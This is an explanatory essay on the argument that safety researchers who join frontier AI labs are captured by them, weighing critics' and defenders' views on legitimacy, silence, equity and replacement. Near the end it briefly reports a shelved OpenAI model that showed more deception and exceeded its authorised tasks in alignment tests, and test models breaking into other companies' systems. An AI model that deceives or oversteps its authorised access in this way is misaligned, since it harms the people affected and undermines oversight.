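# The argument that working at a frontier AI lab is itself a form of capture

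## Who says that a job at a frontier lab is a form of capture, and how far does each critic go?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Each employs safety staff to reduce the risks of its own models. They study whether a model does what its makers intend, test it for dangerous abilities, draft the rules for releasing it, or protect it from theft. Many took the job because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Some critics, who mostly share that fear, think that taking the job defeats its purpose, because the company changes or uses the employee far more than she changes the company.

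### The advice the critics reject

The advice to join a lab came largely out of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The best-known source of this advice is 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit. Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024) gives the recommendation "it's complicated".

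The main argument for joining is access. Research on how to control powerful models goes better with the newest models, plenty of computing power and strong colleagues, and the labs often have more of these than anyone outside. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends some jobs in technical safety research, AI governance, information security and the design of a company's policies for releasing its systems. It also values career capital, the skills, contacts and reputation that make a person more useful later.

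But 80,000 Hours also thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. It includes marketing jobs as well as capabilities work, the research and engineering that make models more powerful. It says that changing a company's culture from within "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join. It also lists hazards much like those the critics describe: colleagues may shift your views for reasons you would not endorse, the pay may keep you there after you think you should go, and the company may restrict what you say once you have left. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. The critics and 80,000 Hours agree on many of the dangers, but disagree about how large they are and whether a careful person can manage them.

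### What "capture" means here

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency set up to police an industry ends up serving it. The economists who popularized the term were thinking of lobbying and rules that suit the firms. Holly Elmore, the most categorical of the critics, focuses on social ties. In mid-2026, in the podcaster Liron Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she described a bank regulator whose office is inside the bank. All his friends work there, and after a while he thinks of himself as working with the bank and no longer for the government.

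The term "capture" fits a lab employee only loosely, because a safety researcher works for the company from her first day, whereas a regulator has a public mandate and a public salary. Nobody would say that an engineer who joined to build products, and built them, had been captured. The charge makes sense only against someone who joined to restrain the company and ended up serving its interests, in what she believes, in what she says, or in how the company uses her presence.

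Critics often combine three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that pay and colleagues, rather than argument, change the employee's beliefs, so that she comes to see the danger as smaller or the company as better. The second is that she remains as alarmed as ever but keeps quiet because of a contract, her prospects or loyalty to friends. The third, the legitimacy effect, is that her presence gives the company credibility whatever she thinks, because recruits, officials and the public reason that a company with such people on its staff must be careful. An employee who loudly criticises her employer has neither changed her mind nor gone quiet, but she may give it more credibility than a silent colleague would, since a firm that tolerates dissent looks trustworthy. The claims also call for different remedies; a ban on gagging clauses, for example, would let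 employees speak more freely but would not address the legitimacy effect.

### Elmore: quit, whatever the job

Elmore, who has a long history in effective altruism, is executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to halt frontier AI development until it is safe to continue. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Elmore (2025) writes that anyone who works for a frontier AI company because it seems to care about saving the world, or in the hope of influencing the company, is "deluded" and should "wake up and quit". She argues that one more well-meaning recruit cannot steer a company of a thousand people that has investors to satisfy and rivals to beat, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way". She makes no exception for safety staff.

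When a reader asked what was wrong with doing safety work at the labs, Elmore answered that in 2016 she had favoured, on balance, putting safety people into OpenAI. The companies were small then, and newcomers had some chance of setting their standards. For her, that changed around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The companies now had a method that worked, a valuable product and a race to win, and she thinks employees from effective altruism had by then lost any power to push through safety measures that were bad for business. She says the next two years proved that OpenAI's safety teams were expendable, and that Anthropic was showing signs of going the same way.

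Her argument is about leverage and has little to do with corruption, the word in her title. If labs reliably corrupted the people who join them, the advice of 2016 would have been bad too, and she doesn't say that it was. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes on AI strategy, replied in the thread that inevitable corruption did not match his impression of the people concerned, and asked how she thought it showed itself. Her replies to him dealt with strategy instead. Readers' votes left her post at 2 points and his objection at 52.

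Elmore calls silence about the danger "the real harm". People keep quiet because they have signed non-disclosure agreements, hope to work at a lab one day, want to cooperate with those inside, or defer to friends who think well of the labs. Only the non-disclosure agreement requires a job at a lab. The other pressures can affect anyone in the same social world, so the complaint is about a whole community, and one person's resignation would do little to reduce the silence.

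Cotton-Barratt accepted that such an effect could exist but disputed what follows from it. His impression was that people who want jobs in AI policy feel the pressure more than people who deal with the labs. He thought the argument shows that some people should keep their distance, but not that everyone should. He also argued that a lab job can give a person a better platform. For example, he believed that a recent Google DeepMind paper on safety had far more effect on public discussion than it would have had if an unaffiliated group had published it. Another commenter, calebp, added that insiders can warn governments and affect how a company deploys its systems, but did not claim that these benefits always outweigh the drawbacks.

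Elmore also said that a mass resignation would change almost nothing at the labs, whether or not they replaced the people who left, but would make the safety movement outside clearer and less impotent. One reader wondered why the companies paid such high salaries to people who made no difference. Another suggested that these employees may help the company build things that sell even if they fail to make it safer. But if so, their leaving ought to slow the company at least a little, and Elmore had said that it would not.

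Elmore and Cotton-Barratt disagree more deeply about what lab employees could achieve outside the labs. Elmore thinks safety research will not finish in time, and that the public must come to see it as wrong to train ever larger models before anyone knows they are safe. She points out that countries have signed non-proliferation treaties before. Cotton-Barratt thinks a pause would be harder to achieve than any such treaty because AI is worth so much economically. He also thinks the necessary consensus is out of reach without some larger shift, for instance among scientists. Anyone who agrees with him has less reason to quit, even if they believe everything Elmore says about working at a lab.

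Her tone has hardened more than her position. In early 2024, in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she said that the labs had "captured the people who cared", and that nobody really concerned about AI safety works with them. She was disappointed that safety people at OpenAI had publicly rallied to Sam Altman, the chief executive, after the board tried to remove him in November 2023. But she also said she understood why people she knew had joined. By 2026 that sympathy had mostly gone. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she told Shapira. She thought it would be just for people to go to jail for knowingly exposing the public to such a risk, though she proposed no particular law and rejected vigilante justice. She is now less alone in telling people to leave. In October 2026 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to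 leave the frontier companies in his letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

### Mowshowitz: it depends on the job

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, does not hold the categorical view, though he can sound nearly as harsh as Elmore. His fullest statement is in an April 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*. He told the host, Rob Wiblin, that he felt very strongly that the organisation's guidance on lab jobs (before its August revision) was wrong, and then called himself a moderate.

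He said that taking a safety role is "a very reasonable thing to be doing" if the applicant has judged for herself that the lab does legitimate safety work and that this work will not in effect turn into capabilities work. He made a separate allowance for Anthropic, saying that someone could reasonably consider a position there after talking to its people and looking hard at what they do, if willing to quit at once when asked to do something that is "not actually good". It is unclear whether that allowance covers capabilities jobs at Anthropic. He named OpenAI and DeepMind "specifically" in his sharpest warning, but later in the conversation he listed Anthropic with them among the companies pushing the frontier forward.

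He condemned seeking influence or career capital by joining the teams that build the next frontier model. He estimated that these teams include hundreds of people worldwide, perhaps a couple of thousand, and asked only that people worried about the risks not be among them. He said that those who do this work are doing a bad thing but aren't necessarily bad people, since they may see the risks differently. His argument applies only to people who share his view of the danger.

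Wiblin countered that far more people work on capabilities than on safety, so one extra person adds proportionally little to capabilities and a lot to safety. A few years of capabilities work followed by a switch to safety might then be a fair trade. Mowshowitz replied that the frontier teams are small and short of talent. They hire nearly everyone good enough, so a recruit speeds up the work and displaces nobody. That also counts against the replacement argument, the claim that if a worried person stays away, someone less worried takes the post. 80,000 Hours finds that argument weak for much the same reason. Mowshowitz also doubted that the switch to safety would ever come, because employees absorb more of a company's culture than they expect. And he thought the trade was wrong in principle, like working for the tobacco company Philip Morris in order to do good afterwards.

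He was sceptical of the whole idea of career capital. He said that almost any other company that builds with AI will teach you a great deal at a tiny fraction of the harm, and that skilled people can get into the right places without a famous employer on their CV. He granted that people learn fastest at the frontier, but thought this argument "proves too much", since it would excuse a job at any harmful enterprise with good training. 80,000 Hours still holds that, for many people, frontier companies offer some of the best career capital available in AI safety.

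In the interview, Wiblin suggested that if everyone worried about AI refuses to join the labs, only people who aren't worried will work there. Mowshowitz asked him to imagine an animal advocate who takes a job at a factory farm to argue from inside for slightly bigger cages. He thought every advocate would see that the plan is bad. Wiblin answered that nobody knows how dangerous AI is, so people in a lab may change their minds as evidence arrives, whereas opinions in the meat business are fixed. Mowshowitz conceded only that this made the plan "marginally less crazy".

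Wiblin's reply deserves a better answer than the farm comparison. That comparison is persuasive because the advocate regards the farm's harm as certain and already under way, but the dispute about the labs is over whether capabilities work is like that. The comparison also doesn't apply to safety staff, whose closest counterpart would be a vet the farm hires to reduce suffering. An advocate might well take the vet's job, just as Mowshowitz would let a worried researcher take the safety post.

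### Carlsmith, and Mowshowitz himself

One recent hire shows how far apart the two critics are. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to effective altruism, to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained the decision at length and wrote that the technology such companies build has a significant probability of destroying humanity's future. Elmore's verdict was "sellout", and a post on her site, *Read "The moral critic of the AI industry"*, reproduces her description of his reasoning as "grade A cope". Her judgment depends only on who the employer is. Under the test Mowshowitz set out in 2024, the answer would depend on whether shaping Claude's character is safety work and whether Carlsmith would walk out.

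Shapira, who supports PauseAI US, suggested a position in between. He said he would feel guilty working at Anthropic unless it let him state on his public profile that he worked there and that somebody should stop the company. That condition would directly address employees' silence, but it might also make the company seem more legitimate, as outspoken dissenters can.

Elmore has since made the same charge against Mowshowitz, who does not work at a lab. She told Shapira that Mowshowitz's enthusiasm for Claude and fondness for Anthropic are "the definition of regulatory capture". She says she asked him when he would write about Anthropic abandoning a version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published policy on safeguards for more capable models, and that he replied he would do it when the company had a minute to breathe. When Shapira asked whether she really thought Mowshowitz's newsletter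 was consistently positive about Anthropic, she said yes.

To say that Mowshowitz has gone silent goes too far, at least judging by his recent writing. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, published on 27 October, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic "a frustrating company" whose conduct is at times "deeply disappointing". He credits it with costly stands and a relatively strong safety culture, though he still considers that culture inadequate, and he was not convinced that a draft AI bill leaked from the company would be better than no bill. He argues that Anthropic may be the best of the alternatives and still be insufficient. A captured commentator could, however, have written some of this.

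## How does the presence of safety staff help a lab, and does their work make up for it?

A lab can gain from hiring a researcher worried about safety even if it ignores everything she recommends. Critics argue that when respected people join a lab, recruits and officials take their presence as a sign that the company is careful. Their friends outside the lab then soften their criticism, and the pressure for regulation weakens. Each step in this account has less evidence behind it than the one before.

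### The legitimacy effect

Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, gave four reasons against doing safety research at companies that hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He thought that safety methods could never catch up with the growing complexity of the models, that safety findings help a company make better products, and that managers under competitive pressure can move a researcher to work she never agreed to do. His fourth reason was "safety-washing", meaning that looking serious about safety makes it easier for a company to recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers.

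Ellen extended the charge to 80,000 Hours, whose job board described openings at the labs as handpicked to help with the world's most pressing problems, even though some were in product engineering or IT support. Benjamin Hilton replied for the organisation that a lab job, even outside safety, could be the best step for some readers. Another reader then asked whether an organisation known for wanting people to do good improves the labs' reputation by sending people to them, and whether having safety-minded people inside outweighs the harm of that. Neither side tried to measure the effect on the labs' reputation.

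The best-supported step in the argument is that safety staff help a lab attract more of them. Carlsmith wrote that he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors because he thought better of its attitude to safety. He also counted having many colleagues who shared his concerns as a benefit of working there. But if Anthropic really is more careful than its rivals, recruits are right to see its safety staff as a good sign, so the critics also have to show that the company gets more credit than it deserves.

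Carlsmith said that some false impression of endorsement might be inevitable, and that he published his reasons for joining Anthropic partly to limit it. He put the chance of catastrophe in double digits, and wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He thought that no company, Anthropic included, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that a wiser world would not currently let any of them try. One reader found the post "a full justification for not working at Anthropic". It is hard to accuse Carlsmith of misleading anyone who read it, but an official who hears only that a well-known philosopher of AI risk has joined Anthropic will see an endorsement and not know about his reservations.

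The only evidence about officials is anecdotal. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a worldwide halt, has said that several elected officials remarked to him on how few lab researchers ask for everyone, including themselves, to be stopped. Soares was arguing for more such statements at the time. His anecdotes are about what lab staff leave unsaid, so they don't show that any official trusted a company because of whom it employed.

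Elmore has made the strongest claim about friends, which is that so many effective altruists work at Anthropic that the movement shields it from scrutiny. She describes the downside of a lab job as "capture and NDA-walling" (an NDA is a non-disclosure agreement), and thinks attachment to "our player" in the race has also kept many effective altruists from supporting her campaign for a pause. When a reader pointed to a critical post about Anthropic, she answered that its title contained the word "maybe", and that people should be protesting outside the company. By that standard, almost any measured criticism counts as shielding. A fairer test would be whether the same people judge Anthropic more gently than OpenAI for similar conduct, but she didn't make that comparison. Carlsmith conceded part of her point. He listed damage to people's willingness to speak out against Anthropic among the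 real downsides of concentrating so much safety talent there, and said he was "biting the bullet" by adding to it.

These critics assert the last step, that softer criticism leads to weaker regulation, but none of them identifies a particular law that failed or was weakened because a lab had safety staff. The effect could still exist, since a bill that nobody proposes leaves no record. But by the summer of 2026 lab employees were publicly asking the American government to do more.

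### Do lab employees keep quiet?

The claim that lab staff stay silent had good support in 2024. That year, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, signed a letter asking the companies to allow open criticism. According to The Hill, they wrote that broad confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies.

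Contracts are only part of the pressure. In 2025 Soares and Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in an online discussion about whether lab researchers who privately favour a ban on building AGI should say so publicly. Nanda thought a ban politically unrealistic and did not intend to call for one. Even if he agreed with a public call for a ban, he said, publishing it would probably go unnoticed or reduce his influence inside the lab, because senior people might come to see safety researchers as troublemakers. He thought a lab was unlikely to fire anyone for this, and that an employee who kept embarrassing the company on podcasts would more likely lose permission to appear on them. He admitted that someone who took his own podcast interviews for his full opinion might draw wrong conclusions.

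Soares replied that politicians are unsure whether the danger is real and look to the people building the technology for a signal. He thought that even a dozen respected people at one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say. If a lab stops a researcher from adding, in passing, that the race is insane, he thinks she should leave and give that as her reason. A former employee of both OpenAI and DeepMind agreed with him, recalling a vague fear of talking publicly that in hindsight had little concrete basis. By contrast, an Anthropic employee who works on capabilities said he regularly told colleagues that a moratorium of several decades would be better than the status quo and suffered little socially for it, though he didn't expect the same at other labs.

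Critics tend to overlook Nanda's further point that many safety researchers who don't call for a halt don't want one. Their silence is then not evidence of capture, unless they came to that opinion because of the job.

Since that exchange, lab employees have spoken out much more. In July 2026, more than a thousand of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about AI that automates AI research. They warned of "a real risk" that progress would outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace" such development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

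Senior signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of its co-founders, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), Mowshowitz reported an early count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn. By that count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

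The letter is weaker evidence against silence than it looks, because signing it was hardly dissent. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026) counted 1,134 signatories in a copy of the list from 28 July, of whom 267 were anonymous. Nearly a quarter of the signatories thus withheld their names from a letter that two of the largest employers supported, though people have reasons for privacy other than fear of an employer.

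Soares called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but "softpedaling". He particularly objected to its opening, where the signatories write that a dramatically better future "is not guaranteed". He wrote that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapse was small or very large. Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was too soft but thought the letter had to be vague to get so many important signatures. That is a reasonable defence of the letter, but it also implies that the most senior insiders would have been harder to recruit for a blunter one.

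Some employees went further under their own names. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI called the situation "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

A harder test for the claim that lab employees stay silent came in September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported that two of Coxon's former colleagues backed him publicly while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making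 it reliably do what people intend) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. He said companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

These statements show that people inside a lab can speak about the danger. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan also criticized his own employer's readiness, and he made it under his own name. Still, it is unclear how much courage this took, because Amodei soon said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, noted that Amodei then published a plan to keep building. When the chief executive shares the alarm, an employee can voice it without opposing the company. Opposition would mean telling the company to stop, and neither Hubinger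 nor Marks did that in the posts Nolan quotes.

Staff have also spoken up when their employers' business was at stake. Earlier in 2026, after Anthropic refused a military arrangement, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI*. Their companies were reportedly negotiating to take Anthropic's place at the time. The subject was different, but the employees were asking their companies to turn down work.

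### What can the staff get done?

Defenders of lab jobs say the work does enough good to justify the credibility it gives the company. In the 2025 thread under Elmore's post, calebp's list of benefits also included well-resourced safety research, influence over colleagues, and being there to steer a lab "during crunch time", when the most dangerous systems arrive. Cotton-Barratt added that people at the labs become better informed on key questions, and that outsiders can see that they are.

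Coxon's resignation supports Cotton-Barratt on this last point. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described in *AISN #81* how public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post, and calls for a slowdown from the companies' chief executives then added to it. An outsider with the same opinions would probably not have had the same audience. But Coxon reached that audience by leaving, so his case is a better argument for having worked at a lab than for staying at one. Cotton-Barratt had allowed for this, saying that having worked at a lab could also give people a platform.

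Carlsmith's main reason for joining Anthropic was to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave, a task he thought his background suited him to unusually well. He acknowledged a strong objection: most of the danger comes from models that disobey their instructions, so better instructions may not help much. He answered that some catastrophes could follow from a model obeying a badly written document, and that it is often unclear whether a model is obeying or disobeying. He also thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, because a leading company can set industry norms, share evidence of danger and support regulation in ways that outsiders can't. But he was wary of any plan that depended on Anthropic doing such things at a crippling cost to its business.

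Before he started, he tried to protect his freedom to speak. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his own work there, but he may write freely on everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He agreed to keep the communications staff informally updated, and wrote that if the arrangement failed, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. Few new hires could negotiate such terms. He also said that he would not feel bound to speak out every time the company did something he disagreed with.

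Joe Rogero, who always advises against joining a lab when software engineers ask him, doubts that most safety work there reduces the danger. He thinks the vast majority of it enables or excuses further scaling and doesn't address the hard problems. His best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it to make models do what people want, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. Rogero credits Anthropic and DeepMind with landmark research, but he objects that a lab will use any finding that can make its models more capable.

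Ellen said that some safety jobs are close to ceremonial. He thought a researcher who cannot hope to keep up with the growth of the models mainly helps the company look responsible, and he would rather labs left such posts empty and admitted they were being reckless. One reader thought even a ceremonial post was worth taking, because its holder would know what was going on, could worry her colleagues over lunch, might blow the whistle, and would be in place if the company's politics changed. Ellen replied that it depended on the whistleblowing. If employees really did expose dangerous practices, he had some hope that their presence was good on balance.

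Rogero sympathizes with that hope but gives three reasons for doubt. Companies share their most sensitive information only with senior people, so a newcomer may never see what she would need to report. A whistleblower usually gets one chance, after which the company will move her away from sensitive work. And there may be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders, so she may wait too long for better proof. The first reason is weaker for a senior person like Hubinger than for a new graduate, which suggests that advice to someone deciding whether to join should differ from advice to a senior person deciding whether to leave.

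The best recent evidence that internal safety work can change a decision comes from OpenAI, which in September 2026 shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the next month. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Someone had to design and run those tests and insist that the result mattered, which counts against Elmore's view that safety teams at OpenAI are expendable.

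It counts less against her narrower claim that employees cannot push through safety measures that are bad for business. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back too. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026) that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, that month. The safety staff stopped one model and delayed the product line by weeks. The pauses that followed the summer's security incidents, in which models under test broke into other companies' systems, had a similar effect. Nolan reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated, but on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but argues that their safety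 efforts are not slowing the race enough. These two cases support him on the pace, though stopping a deceptive model still did some good.

### Would someone else do the job?

A commenter on Ellen's post argued that if a worried researcher stayed away, the company would hire a replacement who was a little less skilled and less motivated to make AI safe. The safety-washing would continue, only slightly less convincingly. The whole company would also become a little less worried, since the beliefs of a group tend to converge. The commenter thought this held even for capabilities jobs, because colleagues can dismiss the fears of someone paid to be afraid more easily than those of an ordinary engineer.

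Ellen replied that this treats a whole community's decision as one person's choice. If the organisations that guide people into AI safety stopped recommending the labs and said why, he argued, the public would learn that people who know the field don't condone the race. He wrote, "I'd rather see less talented sketchy-looking people join the AGI labs." On this view, an unimpressive replacement is an advantage because hiring him gives the company less credibility. Anyone who thinks the quality of the safety work matters will find that alarming.

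Rogero thinks the replacement argument depends on three assumptions: that the worried engineer will be no better than her replacement at advancing capabilities, that she will be better at improving safety, and that she could do nothing more useful elsewhere. He is willing to grant the first but is uncomfortable relying on it, since humanity's future might then rest on her not being too good at her job. He rejects the third outright because he thinks policy work outside the labs is urgent and short of people.

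Mowshowitz addressed the second assumption in a 2024 interview, where he guessed that one extra capabilities hire outweighs one extra alignment hire. If he is right, and the legitimacy a respected safety researcher lends the lab persuades even one good engineer to join the capabilities teams, her presence could do more harm than her research does good. Mowshowitz didn't draw that conclusion, and he considered some safety jobs acceptable. Nobody knows how many engineers such a hire attracts.

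Elmore thinks a mass resignation would change almost nothing at the labs. If so, the replacement argument fails, but this view is hard to reconcile with the legitimacy effect. If safety staff give a company valuable credibility with recruits and officials, losing all of them at once should hurt it. Soares thinks it would, and he expects that policymakers would be startled into paying attention if every alignment researcher resigned and gave the madness of the race as the reason.

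Nanda doubts that a lab depends on its safety researchers for credibility. Much of the ordinary work of training a commercial model is getting it to do what people want, and most of the people who do that work think little about catastrophe and would not resign. A company could present them to politicians as its alignment researchers, and few politicians would notice the difference. If he is right, credibility is easy to replace, and a safety researcher who stays gives the company little that it couldn't get elsewhere. That would equally weaken the case for quitting in protest and the charge that she props up the company's reputation by staying.

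### Access without a lab job

Much of the case for working inside a lab is that outsiders can't see enough. In autumn 2026, both leading American companies began to let some outsiders in. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for danger, access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

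In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explained that he was joining METR because competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He did not describe Anthropic as worse than the others, and thought it had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. His years at Anthropic will presumably make him better at the new job, as people who recommend lab work for its training would expect.

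An embedded evaluator can see much of what an employee sees without being on the company's payroll, but she can't redesign the model or write the document that Carlsmith went to Anthropic to write. Embedding evaluators therefore weakens the argument for taking a lab job to watch the company, but has little effect on the argument for taking one to do the technical work.

Outside inspection may not escape the critics' objections either. A company that invites inspectors in looks more trustworthy, whatever they find. Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they inspect, and Elmore's example of capture was a bank regulator with an office in the bank.

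## Do employees come to believe what the job requires?

Critics think a safety researcher's job will change her beliefs, though she could lend her company credibility or keep quiet about its faults without changing her mind. They describe incremental rationalisation, in which a person accepts a series of small changes, each with a plausible reason, that she would have refused if they had been proposed together at the start. Suppose a researcher joins a lab expecting it to finish its safety tests before every release. A rival launches early, and she agrees that one minor test can wait. At the next release two tests are late, and she compares that with the previous release instead of with what she expected when she joined. After two years, the company routinely tests its models after releasing them, a practice that would have led her to turn down the job at the start.

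### How a worried recruit might lose her worry

In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Mowshowitz listed the pressures on a worried person who takes a capabilities job. Her stock options give her a reason to change her mind, her colleagues are "really gung-ho", and she spends every day trying to make the models better. Wiblin, who was sceptical of plans to change a company from inside, added that an employee with a minority view expects her colleagues to hate her argument, so she decides to make it later, when she has more influence. There is always a plausible reason to wait longer, and in the end she may stop believing the argument because nobody around her agrees with it. Mowshowitz called this the default outcome, in which the employee waits for a moment that never comes.

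He thinks careers in large organisations do this to people generally. He has written a book-length series of essays about it, *Immoral Mazes*, and he told Wiblin that billionaires would do far more good if they still acted on the principles they had when they founded their companies. He conceded that some of this might not apply to OpenAI, which was still fairly new.

His account fits the people who build the models better than it fits safety staff, some of whose jobs he considered acceptable. A safety researcher may hold the same shares and eat lunch with the same colleagues, but she spends her days looking for what is wrong with the models, which ought to keep her aware of the danger.

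In the thread under Elmore's post, a commenter called Jason gave some support to Elmore's claim that influence runs entirely from company to employee. He took no position on whether anyone should work at a lab, but suggested that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige affect their judgement. He also thought people overrate their influence on others and underrate others' influence on them. He suspected that almost everyone believes they exert more influence than they receive, though the two must be equal across a whole group.

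Jason's arithmetic is a good warning to a new recruit, but it applies to the group as a whole. A respected team leader may well influence her colleagues more than they influence her. A recruit also won't necessarily become less worried, since that depends on what her colleagues think. If Samuel Marks is right that Anthropic's more senior employees tend to be more worried, a relaxed newcomer there might become more worried too.

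### Shares in the company

Lab employees receive a large part of their pay as equity (shares in the company or options to buy them). Equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, only after she has worked there for a set time. Until then, it gives her a reason to stay. After that she can leave and keep it, but she still loses money if she does anything that lowers the share price. The sums are enormous. In September 2026 Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Elmore considers even an ordinary outsider's investment in a lab hazardous, because it ties the investor's success to the company's.

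When Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, a reader asked why he was comfortable taking equity. The reader argued that someone who evaluates how Claude should behave should not stand to lose a fortune if he concludes that further training is unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. The shares could bias his judgement, and even if they didn't, the best decision for a shareholder might not be the best one for the world. But he would not casually turn down that much money, which he could give away, use to fund his own projects or spend on his family. He chose to accept the shares for now and give them up later if he came to think he should. He planned to consult friends, advisers and colleagues, but he would still have to decide for himself whether the shares were distorting his judgement.

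Another Anthropic employee said they had never noticed their shares influencing them when they argued for measures that would cost the company money. A reader objected that people don't notice much of what influences them. The employee agreed but thought other pressures mattered far more, including having a social circle at the company, holding a secure, high-status job, and not wanting to hurt people's feelings. If so, refusing equity would remove only a small part of the bias. Another commenter sensibly concluded that an employee should refuse the shares and also plan for how to deal with her friends' influence.

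Some staff intend to give away much of their equity, and one has made a legally binding pledge to donate half of theirs to charity. This weakens the selfish motive, but the conflict of interest remains because the gift shrinks when the share price falls. Someone who expects to save lives with the money might even find it harder to act against the company than someone who wants to buy a bigger house.

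Carlsmith pointed out that if the norm were for only safety staff to refuse equity, safety jobs would pay much less than capabilities jobs, and a researcher who cared about both the danger and the money would have a reason to build models instead. Another commenter thought shares could help an employee argue for safety inside the company, because when she asks colleagues to accept a commercial loss, she can say that she will lose money too.

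Jacob Coxon acted against this incentive. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Mills contrasted him with earlier researchers who had resigned over safety after years of work and had presumably waited for their stock to vest.

### What Bengio, Coxon and Benton report

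In his letter of 8 October 2026, Bengio writes that for a long time he played down the arguments of colleagues who thought the field was building something unsafe, because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" in order to keep doing work he loved. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time. When ChatGPT came out, he realised how far the field had advanced and could no longer ignore the harm his work might do.

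Bengio was a university professor during those years and didn't need stock options to believe what suited him, so his confession is weak evidence about lab jobs in particular. A researcher who quits a lab to do similar work at a university might deceive herself there too. His story also suggests that people can abandon such beliefs when the evidence becomes strong enough, though he now wonders whether the world would be better off if he had listened sooner.

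He says he does not judge people who stay, and grants that there are "real reasons to continue". But he asks them to consider honestly whether their work is helping to bring a catastrophe closer, and tells those who truly put safety first to leave. He has an interest in their answer, because he writes that LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design, lacks "time, and people like you". LawZero has more than $200 million in new commitments from the Canadian and German governments.

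Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, so he was the kind of employee Mowshowitz had in mind. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his resignation statement, which describes his time at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it well but believed that no one else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to build the technology themselves. He had heard executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they toned down for the press.

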